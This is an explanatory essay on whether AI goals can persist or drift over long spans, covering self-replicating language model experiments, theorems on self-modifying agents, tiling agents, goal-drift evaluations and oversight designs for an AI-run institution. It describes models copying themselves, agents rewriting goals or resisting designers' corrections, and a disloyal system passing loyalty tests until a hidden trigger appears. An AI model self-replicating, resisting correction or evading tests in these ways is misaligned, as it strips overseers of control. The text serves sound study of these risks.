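DNA copying is much more accurate than that. Enzymes proofread the new strand, and by the usual textbook estimates a bacterium makes about one error per billion letters or fewer. Its genome is only a few million letters long, so nearly all its offspring are exact copies. A human child has dozens of new mutations because the human genome is a thousand times longer and passes through many cell divisions. Natural selection then tends to remove the harmful mutations.

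A digital replicator with error correction hardly needs selection to keep its description intact. Without error correction, at one error per million bits, the bolt machine's 10^12-bit description would be far above the error threshold, since the chance of an exact copy would be about e^(−1,000,000). With nine copies of the description and yearly repair, the chance of any error in a year is about 10^−16, so a tiny reproductive advantage over the mutants is enough for selection to preserve the original.

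The original goal, though, may give a machine no reproductive advantage. A machine whose file has changed from bolts to nuts reproduces as fast as the original, so σ = 1 and no error rate above zero satisfies Eigen's condition. If making bolts uses up steel that could have gone into new machines, mutants that make neither bolts nor nuts may reproduce faster than the original, which would put σ below 1. Preserving the goal then depends on accurate copying, or on somebody removing the machines that have changed.

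### A genome for language models

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested some of this on real neural networks. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by its training. An AI agent with access to its weights file can copy the file and run the copy, and tests in 2026 showed models copying themselves across machines. Such copies are exact, so a lineage of them cannot evolve. Hintze asked whether a language model could also reproduce with errors that its descendants inherit, and he compared five modes of reproduction.

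| Mode | What the offspring inherits | Where variation comes from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The exact weights | Nowhere | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Retraining from a genome | A text | Slips in writing out the text | Replicates; selected parts adapt and the rest drifts |
| Weights as the genome | The weights | Random changes made while copying | Melts down, freezes or stalls |
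| Teaching | A text and part of the parent's knowledge | Slips in writing out the text | Passes on the text almost exactly, the knowledge only in part |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | Not tested |

Most of the experiments used tiny models, with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, because retraining makes every generation expensive.

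The genome is a text that is both run as code and copied, as in von Neumann's design. A program around the model, which Hintze calls the box, runs the code, which trains a new model to output the same text. The box then prompts the new model, and the output becomes the genome of the next generation. The box picks each character at random according to the model's probabilities, so it sometimes picks a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations.

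Hintze followed a genome of 1,791 bytes for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. The numbers of exact copies were 14, 15 and 14. The other 17 offspring all contained wrong characters, and none of them could reproduce. One garbled the name under which it should have saved the new model, so the box could not find the model. If the errors were independent, 43 exact copies out of 60 means about one error per 5,400 bytes. That is a very high error rate by biological standards, but it did not endanger the lineage, because the mutants left no offspring to compete with it.

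Lethal mutations cannot be used to test whether variation is heritable, so Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the model copies but the computer never executes. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and that offspring could still reproduce. All 20 of its children had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 children of one of those children.

An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote these genomes and ran the experiments under Hintze's direction. To test whether other models could write a working genome, he gave them a description of what the box does and up to five rounds to produce one. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven mid-sized open models, one with 27 billion weights and the other with 31 billion. None of the eighteen models he ran locally, which had at most 30 billion weights, succeeded. So building a replicator of this kind takes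 a capable model, but several companies' models are now capable enough.

### What selection improved and what drifted

The 1,791-byte genome copied itself too well to leave much room for improvement. Hintze therefore built one that copied itself poorly, with only 5.5% of its offspring being exact copies, and put 100 of them in competition. Each had the same amount of computation to divide between training itself and producing offspring. The genome included 48 short lines, its genes, which set properties such as the network's size and learning speed.

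The population nearly died out, with only 7 to 12 of the 100 models able to reproduce in the first three generations after the start. After 16 generations, copy fidelity, the share of offspring identical to their parent, had risen to 92%. Two mutations caused the rise, each by deleting a line break and so disabling two genes. One made the network wider and the other made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had both.

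An earlier version of the experiment selected parents by how few resources they used to replicate, regardless of whether their offspring worked. A mutant that had destroyed its own genes used very few because it hardly trained its model. It took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population was extinct in generation 18.

Hintze then followed three single lineages for longer, each with different extra content in its genome.

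In one case, a language model copied a short story that it never used. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and parts of many words, and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. Selection for efficient and accurate copying meanwhile reduced the resources needed for each copy more than 20,000-fold.

Another carried 100 facts as questions and answers. The first model answered every question correctly, but selection did not depend on the answers. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the model got 84 right.

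The third lineage was selected for skill at a small game in which a player with a blind spot has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. This takes some memory, because the player cannot tell the blocks apart at a single glance. The genome held the player's strategy as 64 letters, and its training code deliberately varied only those letters. The score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps.

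But selection in this lineage depended only on the score, and other parts of the genome decayed. At step 2, a mutation in the training code doubled the resources needed to make a copy in most of the models. At step 97, another mutation damaged the part that varied the letters, so that it could no longer produce three of the twelve letters in use.

These are single runs with tiny models, but the pattern fits Eigen's condition with σ = 1. Like the short story, a goal that doesn't affect reproduction has no selection to preserve it. The game strategy lasted because Hintze's program scored it at every step and kept only good players. A lineage left to itself would have no such scoring unless its designers built it in.

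### Weights as the genome

Retraining every generation takes a lot of compute, so Hintze also tried a replicator that passes on its weights directly. The model outputs a memorised program, which copies the model's weights with small random changes. The offspring inherits the changed weights but not the program text. The text also includes a strategy for the block game, which determines how many offspring a model has.

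He ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. On average, the working models improved from 50% correct to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. No population came close to the perfect strategy that the retrained lineage had found in 107 steps.

At the highest mutation rate, about one weight changed in each child, and most populations died out. About 70% of the text was program code, so most changes that affected the text damaged the code. Harmful changes built up faster than selection could remove them, a process biologists call mutational meltdown.

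Twelve populations at this rate survived because their weights stopped changing. In nearly all their working members, the same two characters had appeared in the line of code that alters the weights and turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program copied the weights unchanged. A model with this defect has a large advantage because none of its children is a lethal mutant, and its descendants took over. For 20 generations, every child in these populations had exactly the same weights as its parent.

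Hintze tried to prevent freezing by giving children identical to their parents a fitness of zero. All 80 populations he ran under this rule died out, either through meltdown or because too few children differed from their parents.

The trouble seems to be that the random mutations affect both the copying code and the game strategy. Improving the strategy takes a fair number of mutations, but most of them break the copying, so selection lowers the mutation rate. Hintze leaves open whether a better design could avoid this.

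### Teaching a child

A large language model cannot write everything it has learned into a genome, but it can produce a great deal of text for a new model to learn from. Hintze tested this on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model with 0.6 billion weights that its developers had trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The child model had the same structure but started with random weights. It learned to match its parent's predictions on text that the parent had written, and it also learned the genome.

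After a child had trained on about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote worked, and many were exact copies.

The child model recovered only part of its parent's knowledge. Hintze measured how far above guessing the parent scored on seven standard tests, and how much of that margin the child recovered. After training on two billion tokens, the child recovered about a third. His best-fitting curve levels off at about 41% however much training the child gets, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so this ceiling is uncertain. The losses were systematic. The child did worst on the kinds of text its parent rarely generated unprompted, and it kept more of the facts its parent was most confident about.

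Hintze measured the losses for only one generation and expects each further one to lose more. If every child kept a third of its parent's margin, a great-grandchild would have less than 4% of the original's.

Training a child model on two billion tokens took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, or three on a consumer graphics card. He estimates that training a population of 100 children, each with five times as much training, would take four and a half years on one such card. Cheaper hardware and better methods will presumably shorten this, but they would not necessarily stop the loss of knowledge.

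Lock-in therefore depends a good deal on how the goal is stored. A goal written as a short text could pass through many generations of teaching intact, although a later generation might interpret the text differently. If the goal exists only as a set of learned tendencies, it would suffer the same losses as the rest of what the parent knows.

### Exact copying or adaptation

Hintze's central finding is that selection favours more accurate copying in every mode, and that a language model can become a more accurate copier than any organism. In living things, chance and the resources that accuracy requires keep the mutation rate above some minimum. A language model can lower its rate to zero, as the twelve frozen populations did. It then copies itself exactly and stops evolving, so selection for accuracy may end evolution in such replicators.

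Perfect copying helps an agent that wants to keep its goal, as long as its surroundings stay the same. A line of bolt-making machines whose design never changed would copy itself perfectly until the ore ran out, and then it would have no way to develop a furnace for scrap metal.

Hintze asks whether a model capable enough to choose would prefer perfect copies or imperfect reproduction with the chance to adapt. His experiments don't measure preference, and his discussion answers the question only indirectly. He argues that accuracy benefits a replicator however it reproduces, that teaching takes too many resources and loses too much for large models, and that copying the weights exactly ends evolution. He suggests instead copying the weights and then fine-tuning the copy (training it a little further) on a set of texts that each generation inherits and varies. He calls this Lamarckian self-modification,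 because the offspring would inherit what its parent had learned.

He ends by asking any AI system that reads the paper not to make itself evolve. One of his reasons is that, after enough generations, its descendants would no longer be the same system.

That reason should matter to an agent of the kind Omohundro described, which judges every change by its present goal. Such an agent does not want random changes to its goal, and adaptation is useful to it only as a means. It would probably copy its goal exactly and look for some other way to adapt, such as designing the new furnace itself and sending the plans to every machine.

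The block-game lineage was a crude attempt at this. It was supposed to vary only its strategy, but on average 4 of every 20 offspring differed from their parent in something other than strategy. Error-correcting codes could have prevented those changes with little overhead.

Fine-tuning is harder to confine in this way because it adjusts the model's weights, and a language model's goal may not be stored separately from them. A child could therefore start as an exact copy and finish its training with somewhat different aims. An error-correcting code applied after training would preserve the new weights perfectly, so it would not restore the original aims.

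## Goal drift in agents that learn and rewrite themselves

An error-correcting code can keep the bolt machine's goal file identical for a billion years. But the machine still has to interpret the file, and its interpretation depends on what it believes about the world.

Suppose the file defines bolts as threaded steel rods. After ten thousand years of experiments with alloys, the machines adopt a better theory of materials, which sorts metals by crystal structure and has no category that matches "steel". Some of the metals it groups together contain hardly any iron. The file has not changed, but it no longer determines whether a rod made of one of these metals counts as a bolt.

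### When the concepts change

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this situation an ontological crisis. An ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains. In his example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

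Omohundro's argument for goal preservation doesn't show that an agent will keep its goal when it starts describing the world in new terms. In the argument, the agent judges every change by its present utility function, but that function only scores states described in the old terms. The agent has to translate the function before it can judge anything in the new terms, and the old goal doesn't determine how to translate it.

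de Blanc proposed a method for simple cases. Call the old model O0 and the new one O1. Each has a finite list of hidden states, with probabilities for how actions move the agent between states and for what it observes in each. The method looks for a map φ that turns every state of O1 into a set of probabilities over the states of O0. If U scores the old states, then U applied after φ scores the new ones. To find φ, a program also looks for a map in the other direction, and adjusts the pair until each model can predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible.

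He tried it on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four places, which it must replace with a model that has five. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore scores 1 and everywhere else scores 0, which is what most people would expect.

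That goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the ends. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the same map would give a score of 1 to the new fourth place and about 0.5 to the middle one. Translating those scores back into the old model gives 0.86 to the third place and 0.13 to the second, so part of the goal has moved to a neighbouring place. An agent that keeps its original goal on file can translate from it each time, which stops such losses from accumulating, but it still needs a good translation for every new theory. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

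Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. The bolt machine would then maximise the count on its bolt sensor. De Blanc rejected this because the count is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the machine may find that shaking the sensor is easier than making bolts. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard instead proposed that the goal include specifications for recognising the right objects in whatever model the agent learns. The goal would then refer to bolts rather than sensor readings, but its meaning could still shift if a new model changed which objects match the specifications.

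Whether such a change is goal drift depends on whether the earlier machine would have approved. It might well have welcomed learning that some of what it called "steel" was not steel. In other cases, there may be no fact about whether it would have approved, because it lacked the concepts to understand the question.

### Goals without a file

The bolt machine has its goal in a file. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, thinks advanced AI could instead be a society of interacting parts, each pursuing its own ends, with no overall utility function. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who observes that small parts holding the values are harder to isolate in larger complex systems, because many parts influence what the system does.

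The bolt factory could consist of thousands of programs that buy ore, schedule furnaces and reject bad castings. It would make bolts because of how these programs work together. If the buying program got a little better at getting cheap scrap, the factory might shift towards products that scrap is good for. This could happen without anyone editing a goal, and there would be no master copy of the goal to restore.

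Hanson allows that designers could avoid some of this by storing an AI's values redundantly in small modules insulated from changes elsewhere. Tomasik adds that software is much easier to alter than a brain, so without deliberate protection, advanced AI could make goals drift faster than human values have.

### What a perfect maximiser does

For an agent that does have a separate goal, the theory is much clearer. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. In their model, the agent does two things at each step: it acts on the world, and it chooses the program or the goal that it will use at the next step. It values a choice by

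Q = expected value of (u + γV)

Here u is the utility of the current step, between 0 and 1, V is the value of everything afterwards, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later utility count for less. An agent can score at most 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and one step per year, that is 100.

The result depends on how the agent works out V.

| Agent | Goal that scores the future | Program it expects to run | Result |
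|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | The present or the new one | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | The present one | May damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The new one | Makes only harmless changes |

A hedonistic bolt-making machine can replace its goal with "every outcome scores 1" and expect the maximum total score of 100 without making any bolts. An ignorant machine predicts that it will keep acting as it does now whatever program it installs, so it rates every rewrite as equally good and may install a broken program.

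The realistic machine behaves as Omohundro expected. Suppose its current program is the best possible by the original goal. Installing a successor that would act worse after some observation would lower its expected score, because every observation has some chance of occurring under the model. Keeping the current program would score higher, so the best possible program would not install that successor. Any successor it does install must therefore also be the best possible, and the same argument applies to every later rewrite. Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal program leaves itself alone, whereas Everitt and colleagues showed that no optimal program makes a harmful change.

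Everitt and colleagues concede that part of this result is nearly tautological, since a realistic agent is by definition one that values the right thing. Such results depend heavily on their assumptions. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) assumes that the agent has enough computing power to calculate the values exactly, and that the environment can affect the agent only through its observations and actions. Over a billion years, the second assumption excludes radiation damage and hostile rivals. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which of its actions will alter it. Their theorem covers only changes to the goal, so a realistic machine might still tamper with its bolt sensor if its goal refers to the sensor's readings.

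Where the assumptions do hold, the agent keeps whatever goal it started with, including any mistakes in it, and will resist designers who try to correct them. If the designers meant it to improve its goal through learning that replaces its utility function, the agent has reason to rewrite itself to stop that learning.

### How small errors can grow

No real machine picks the best action every time. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but lets the agent be imperfect in four ways. The agent can make slightly suboptimal choices, have a slightly wrong goal, have slightly wrong beliefs, or discount the future too steeply. Only the suboptimal choices can do damage that grows with time.

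They call an agent an ε-optimiser if its expected score is within ε of the best possible. The proof takes a few lines. A loss of δ that happens t years from now counts as only γ^t × δ today. The agent tolerates a loss of up to ε today, so it may accept any future loss for which γ^t × δ is at most ε. The loss it can suffer by year t is therefore as large as

ε / γ^t

until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, an error of one part in 100,000, this gives:

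| Years from the start | Largest expected loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 23 |
| 1,146 or more | 100 |

Tětek and colleagues give an example that comes close to this limit. If the bolt machine followed their example, successive versions would make bolts at full speed for 1,146 years, each installing the next. All later versions would make none. Judged from the first day, the plan is almost perfect, because bolts so far in the future hardly count.

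Better optimisation doesn't delay this by much. Cutting the error ε by a factor of 100,000 only doubles the time to a total loss. The discount rate matters more. If it is one in a million per year instead of 1%, an error of one part in 100,000 could take about 11.5 million years to become total. An agent meant to last a trillion years would want almost no discounting, but designers may need discounting to make planning tractable.

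Mistaken knowledge, by contrast, causes a loss that does not grow over time. If the machine's goal is off by 0.001 at every step, it loses at most 0.2 out of 100. If its beliefs are off by 0.001, it can lose up to about 18. A perfect optimiser with slightly wrong knowledge still judges every rewrite correctly by that knowledge, so it never installs a successor that it would consider worse.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate this way. Agents that cannot rewrite themselves do better in their analysis, but this seems to depend on the assumption that a fixed agent stays within ε in every later situation. A fixed program could also contain an instruction to stop after 1,146 years and still pass as an ε-optimiser on the first day. Self-modification makes the assumption harder to justify, because a rewriting agent's later programs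 do not exist yet when somebody tests the first.

### A billion rewrites

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that any agent which rewrites itself without proving the changes correct will eventually go wrong. In his argument, which Tomasik quotes, each rewrite has an independent chance of failure, so over a billion rewrites failure is almost certain.

If each rewrite has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the agent's goal, the chance that the goal survives a billion rewrites is about 37%, by the same arithmetic as for a constant yearly hazard. If the chance of corruption is one in a million per rewrite, the chance of survival drops to about 10^−434. For a 99% chance of no corruption over a billion rewrites, the agent needs a failure rate of no more than about one in a hundred billion per rewrite.

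Requiring a proof of safety would make the risks of the rewrites depend on one another. Suppose the machine accepts only rewrites it has proved safe, and there is a 1% chance that the method of proof contains a mistake. If the method is sound, all billion rewrites are safe, so the overall chance of success is at least 99%, however many there are. Shared causes of failure are much better for a chain of rewrites, where every rewrite has to be safe, than for backups, where only one has to survive.

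Yudkowsky's "guaranteed" is somewhat too strong. As with the yearly risks to the backups, the chance of lasting forever stays above zero if the risk per rewrite shrinks fast enough. An agent might manage that without proofs if its tests kept improving, or it could rewrite itself less often. Neither Yudkowsky's calculation nor this one includes the possibility that other machines notice a bad rewrite and undo it.

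Proofs of this kind also play little part in how people build AI. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical agent, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its code only after proving that the change increases its expected utility. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) presents a practical approximation and describes recent coding agents that edit their own code in a search that favours versions with higher scores on programming tests. These scores are evidence only about what the tests measure. In Hintze's experiments, the parts of a genome that selection did not score decayed, and something similar could happen to a goal that is not tested.

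Tomasik suspects a trade-off between how well a system can learn and how easily anyone can prove things about it. He also notes that agents with rivals may be too rushed to check.

### The trouble with trusting an equal

Even an agent built to reason by proof faces a logical difficulty. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design fails because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955.

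Suppose bolt machine A takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build machine B, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same T. A cannot list everything B will do, since it is building B to find actions that A has not thought of. It does know that B will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe. So, to approve of B, A needs to prove this in T for every b:

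If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

The statement above means only that T can be relied on. By Löb's theorem, though, a consistent system of this kind can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. To prove the statement for every action, T would have to prove that every action is safe, including melting down the factory. A therefore cannot approve of B, even though B reasons exactly as A does.

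A machine can prove that a weaker system than its own is reliable. Let T1 be T plus the assumption that T is reliable, T2 be T1 plus the assumption that T1 is reliable, and so on. A machine that uses T100 can build one that uses T99, but after 100 generations the line reaches T and has to stop. This limit may matter less for a finite lock-in, because a line that started a billion levels up could make a billion rewrites, though each machine could prove a little less than its parent.

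Another repair, parametric polymorphism, replaces the level with an unspecified number κ, so that parent and child can run the same code. According to the discussion of the forum post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an agent of this type can always build another like itself and can prove that it can. The first agents shown to approve of their equals, according to the same discussion, were satisficers, which accept any result that is good enough. Agents that improve on some fallback plan came next. The discussion treats a full maximiser, the kind in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, as out of reach.

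*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives a different construction. Program X accepts a successor Y if ordinary arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. Y cannot lose in one step, so X cannot lose in two, so Y cannot lose in two, and so on for any number of steps. X accepts itself, modified versions of itself, and any program that arithmetic proves to be a winner. The argument assumes from outside that arithmetic is sound, which few people doubt. The post leaves open how far the idea generalises.

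These questions still arise for agents with limited memory. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources.

The obstacle blocks one natural design, and it has several partial fixes. But nobody seems to have a proof that covers a learning machine with uncertain beliefs about a messy world, which is the case that matters for lock-in.

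### No test for every change

Eubanks worries that a self-editing system might drop the rule that keeps it alive. To rule this out, the system would have to check every edit it might ever make. An edit made because energy is scarce might cause later edits, and each of those could lead to more.

Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no general procedure can perform this check. Suppose the bolt machines had a program C that could always tell correctly whether a proposed change would end in self-destruction. Somebody could then write a change that runs C on itself, melts the machine down if C returns "safe", and carries on making bolts if C returns "fatal". C is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to any non-trivial question about what a program will do, including whether a changed machine will keep making bolts.

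This rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible change, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know". An agent chooses its own changes, so it can reject any it cannot verify. Eubanks himself quotes Byron Cook, who led a project on proving that programs terminate, as saying that future tools might succeed on 99.9% of programs written by humans. If the tool never wrongly approves a change, its failures on the other 0.1% make the bolt machine reject a few good furnaces but do not endanger its goal.

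Eubanks reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. He multiplies the agent's chance of survival by 1 − Ω, where Ω is the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's number for the chance that a random program halts. No algorithm can compute Ω, so he treats it as lowering the chance of survival by an unknown amount. But Ω describes programs chosen at random, and an agent that inspects its changes does not choose them at random, so Ω seems to have little bearing on how long such an agent will last.

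Strictly speaking, the halting problem concerns machines with unlimited memory. A closed machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so it must halt or start repeating itself within 2^n steps, and an observer could find out which by waiting. For the bolt machine, with its 10^12 bits, that wait would be longer than any time span discussed here. The machine is also not closed, because it keeps receiving new observations. In practice, it has to rely on proofs and on keeping its changes simple.

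### Drift in language model agents

Researchers can already test AI agents for goal drift, though over much shorter periods. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Rauno Arike and colleagues, 2025) put agents in charge of simulated stock trading. Initial instructions gave each agent an explicit goal, and the environment then pushed it towards a competing one. All of the models drifted to some extent, but the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift was correlated with the models' tendency to continue patterns in their context, which grew as the context got longer.

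The written goal and the models' weights had not changed, so this is a real case of a perfectly stored goal losing influence over behaviour. The cause appears to be the agent's own history competing with its instructions, which is more mundane than an ontological crisis. Starting a fresh copy with an empty history should undo this type of drift, but it would not undo a change in the weights.

Experiments like this can show that a kind of drift exists and help to find its cause, but they are much weaker evidence that drift is rare. If a team watches agents for a total of n years and sees no drift, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n per year. A hundred drift-free runs of ten hours each add up to 1,000 hours, which rules out only rates above roughly one case every two weeks.

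Running many copies could in principle make up for the lack of time, but only if three-year-old machines are a fair sample of million-year-old ones. In that case, a million copies that ran for three years without a single case would lower the limit to about one case per million years of running. The trading agents' drift got worse as the run went on, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. The copies also would not have encountered the theory of materials that their descendants will discover in ten thousand years.

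## An AI-run institution built to keep its goals

Nobody can yet prove, or show by testing, that a single learning agent will keep its goal for a million years. An institution made up of many AI systems might still keep its goal even if some of them drifted, just as a bank can survive a dishonest clerk as long as other people check the accounts.

Suppose the town near the bolt machines sets up an institution of this kind. Its goal is to have the townspeople decide every major question by democratic vote, and AI systems do all its work. In a million years, will it still be doing what its founders intended?

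### Four premises

Forethought argues that an AI-run institution could keep its goals for a very long time, once AI systems can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They need not be cleverer than people. The argument is about feasibility and mostly leaves open whether anybody would choose to build such an institution. It has four premises.

| Premise | Main support | Forethought's confidence |
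|---|---|---|
| The institution can store a detailed goal without losing information | Error correction, with copies in many places | Solid |
| It can build AI workers that pursue the goal | Slow, thorough testing without pressure from rivals | Somewhat less certain |
| It can stop drift in its members from changing what it does | Resets, votes and supervision | Somewhat less certain |
| It can keep its power once nobody contests it | Far more loyal AI systems than possible rebels | Solid |

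The first premise covers whole minds as well as written rules. Written rules alone preserve too little. For example, nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a dilemma that modern technology created, because they did not write down enough of their views. The institution would therefore store a mind, which could be an emulation (a computer simulation of a particular person's brain) or an AI system that had spent years discussing hard cases with the founders. When a new case came up, the institution would start the mind and ask it.

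The second premise raises the alignment problem, which is how to get advanced AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Forethought grants that nobody has solved it, but argues that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The institution needs only human-level AI workers, and without rivals it can use methods too inefficient for a company in a race. The workers' values also don't have to match the founders' exactly. For example, a system that guards against weapons of mass destruction can disagree with its designers about marginal cases if it stops all the clear ones.

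Emulated people would share human goals from the start, but they might make poor workers. Each copy would care about its own happiness, so copies of the same person could come into conflict. They would also change their minds, as people do.

Tomasik's doubt about whether advanced AI will have a separate goal at all applies to institutions too. He expects that even a world government's values would shift as the make-up of society changed. He considers a remedy in which the government chooses one explicit goal and forces every agent to adopt it. Totalitarian states have tried roughly this with people, with moderate and short-lived success. It might work better on software, since a government could edit out any urge to rebel.

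In the Forethought design, the workers only have to want to do what the stored judge would recommend, and to ask when they are unsure. This motive is simpler to check than loyalty to a complicated set of values. But one corrupted judge could mislead everybody, so Forethought suggests having several judges, who would settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

### Ten thousand new voters

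Suppose that four thousand years after the founding, people learn to copy their minds into computers. A citizen makes 10,000 copies of herself, and they all register to vote in a town of 15,000 people. The founders never discussed anything like this. If the institution lets the copies vote, one person's opinions could decide most elections. If it refuses, 10,000 thinking beings will live under laws they have no say in.

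The AI clerk that receives the registrations has a lot of experience with elections. Under Forethought's procedures, this experience is a reason for caution, because it might have changed the clerk's values. The institution resets its clerks to a tested state every night, so this clerk has forgotten the similar case it saw last month unless it left itself notes, and notes can pass on a changed view as well as facts. Some jobs need years of context, which rules out frequent resets, so the institution has to rely on supervision for those.

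The clerk passes the case up, and the institution starts a fresh copy of the original judge. This copy's goals have had no chance to drift, but it knows nothing about the last 4,000 years. It has to learn what a copied mind is, whether copies come to disagree with each other, and what they want. That takes time, and each new fact could change how it understands its goal. Giving it only the facts the case requires reduces the danger, but somebody more experienced has to decide which facts those are.

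Tomasik raises a similar problem for proposals to keep a human in charge of an AI's big decisions. Voters already find it hard to judge which policies would get them what they want, and a single person asked to judge a galaxy-wide civilisation would find it much harder. A judge from the year of the founding would face much the same difficulty.

To make the ruling depend less on the briefing, the institution starts nine copies as judges and gives them the same facts in different orders. Some hear first about the election that one woman could swamp, others from a copy who faces a tax she cannot vote on. If the order changes the ruling, the ruling depends on something the judges themselves consider irrelevant. The judges then compare notes and advise on how to brief further copies. This process takes at least nine times the work of a single ruling.

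The judges vote six to three that all copies of one person must share one vote. Majority voting corrects random errors, as it does with stored bits. If each judge had an independent 10% chance of erring, a majority of the nine would err in about one case in 1,100. Voting is harder when there are too many possible answers to list, so Forethought suggests having a few systems propose plans, which a majority must then approve as safe. The approved plan may not be the best one available.

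Next, a less-informed copy of the judge checks the ruling. It hears only a summary, and objects if the better-informed judges seem to have broken a rule that it never wanted broken. Its response depends heavily on how the summary is worded. It would probably object if told that "ten thousand adults have lost the vote", but might approve if told that "nobody gets more than one vote". Forethought notes that incomplete summaries can easily make good decisions sound terrible, so the copy needs either a strict standard for a fair summary or a very high threshold for objecting. A high threshold lets more corrupted rulings through, but a low one stops the institution from acting on any idea it can't explain to a copy whose knowledge is 4,000 years out of date.

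If the supervisor still objects and new panels keep splitting, the institution can stop thinking about the question and choose something that is clearly not a disaster, such as a ban on copying minds. It can also build weak AI systems that recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from everyone else. To be safer still, it could halt all philosophy, or also halt technological development so that no new dilemmas arise. The ban would deprive the town of any benefits of mind copying, and an institution that halted technology too early might never develop the spaceflight it needs to outlive the Earth.

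Even an incoherent set of values could survive this way, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence. Forethought considers it possible that all institutions that take philosophy seriously would end up behaving very similarly, for instance because there are moral truths to discover. If so, only institutions that avoided some philosophical questions could lock in a wide variety of goals.

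Such a refusal can conflict with the town's democratic goal. If the voters want to hear the forbidden argument, the institution has to overrule them to protect their right to decide. Forethought describes a similar conflict for an institution that aims to keep power, obey a population and leave its beliefs alone. If a new technology makes people want to replace the institution, it has to give up one of these three aims.

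### What the checks can miss

The nine judges are copies of one mind, so they are open to common-cause failure. If there is a 1% chance that this case triggers a flaw in every copy, the chance of a bad ruling is about 1.1%, and even a panel of 999 would not bring it below 1%. Briefing the judges differently varies the evidence they see, but the same mind still weighs it. Using judges of different designs would help, as it does for backups, though they might then disagree about what the goal means.

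In the comments on the Forethought report, Wei Dai described how such a flaw could lead an institution to stop serving its goal without meaning to. In his example, a civilisation has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but most of the civilisation's AI systems share a weakness in reasoning that leads them to accept it, so they adopt a design that produces something other than pleasure. Dai did not see how anyone could build a filter to catch every argument of this kind.

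Finnveden replied that the institution could be "unreasonably conservative", with most of its AI systems doing narrow jobs, a few working on technology, and none doing anything resembling philosophy. He added that this seems like a bad idea. Dai pointed out that new technology often raises philosophical questions, including how to use it safely, so an institution may not be able to stop philosophical thinking while it continues to develop technology. Finnveden guessed that competent civilisations trying to get things right would probably succeed, given time and open minds. He may be right, but he has much weaker support for this than for his claims about data storage.

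The goal may also fail to settle a case. Suppose the founders' idea of democracy does not cover copied minds, and each judge is equally likely to rule either way. A panel of nine will still produce a majority, but a second panel would contradict it half the time. Enlarging the panel does not help, because there is no right answer for the votes to converge on.

The institution could stay consistent by treating the first ruling as binding. But if one such case came up every century, after a million years it would have 10,000 precedents, each of which could have gone the other way. The result might be a form of government that the founders would not recognise as democratic, even though every judge was a perfect copy of the original.

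Loyalty tests have to work for just as long. Forethought proposes that AI systems test copies of one another in simulated crises, including some that the tested system cannot distinguish from real ones. However, testers cannot simulate every input. Multiplying two huge prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes from the product. A disloyal system could behave well until somebody showed it the two prime factors of a particular number. It could check them at once by multiplying them, but the testers would have no practical way to find them and include them in a test.

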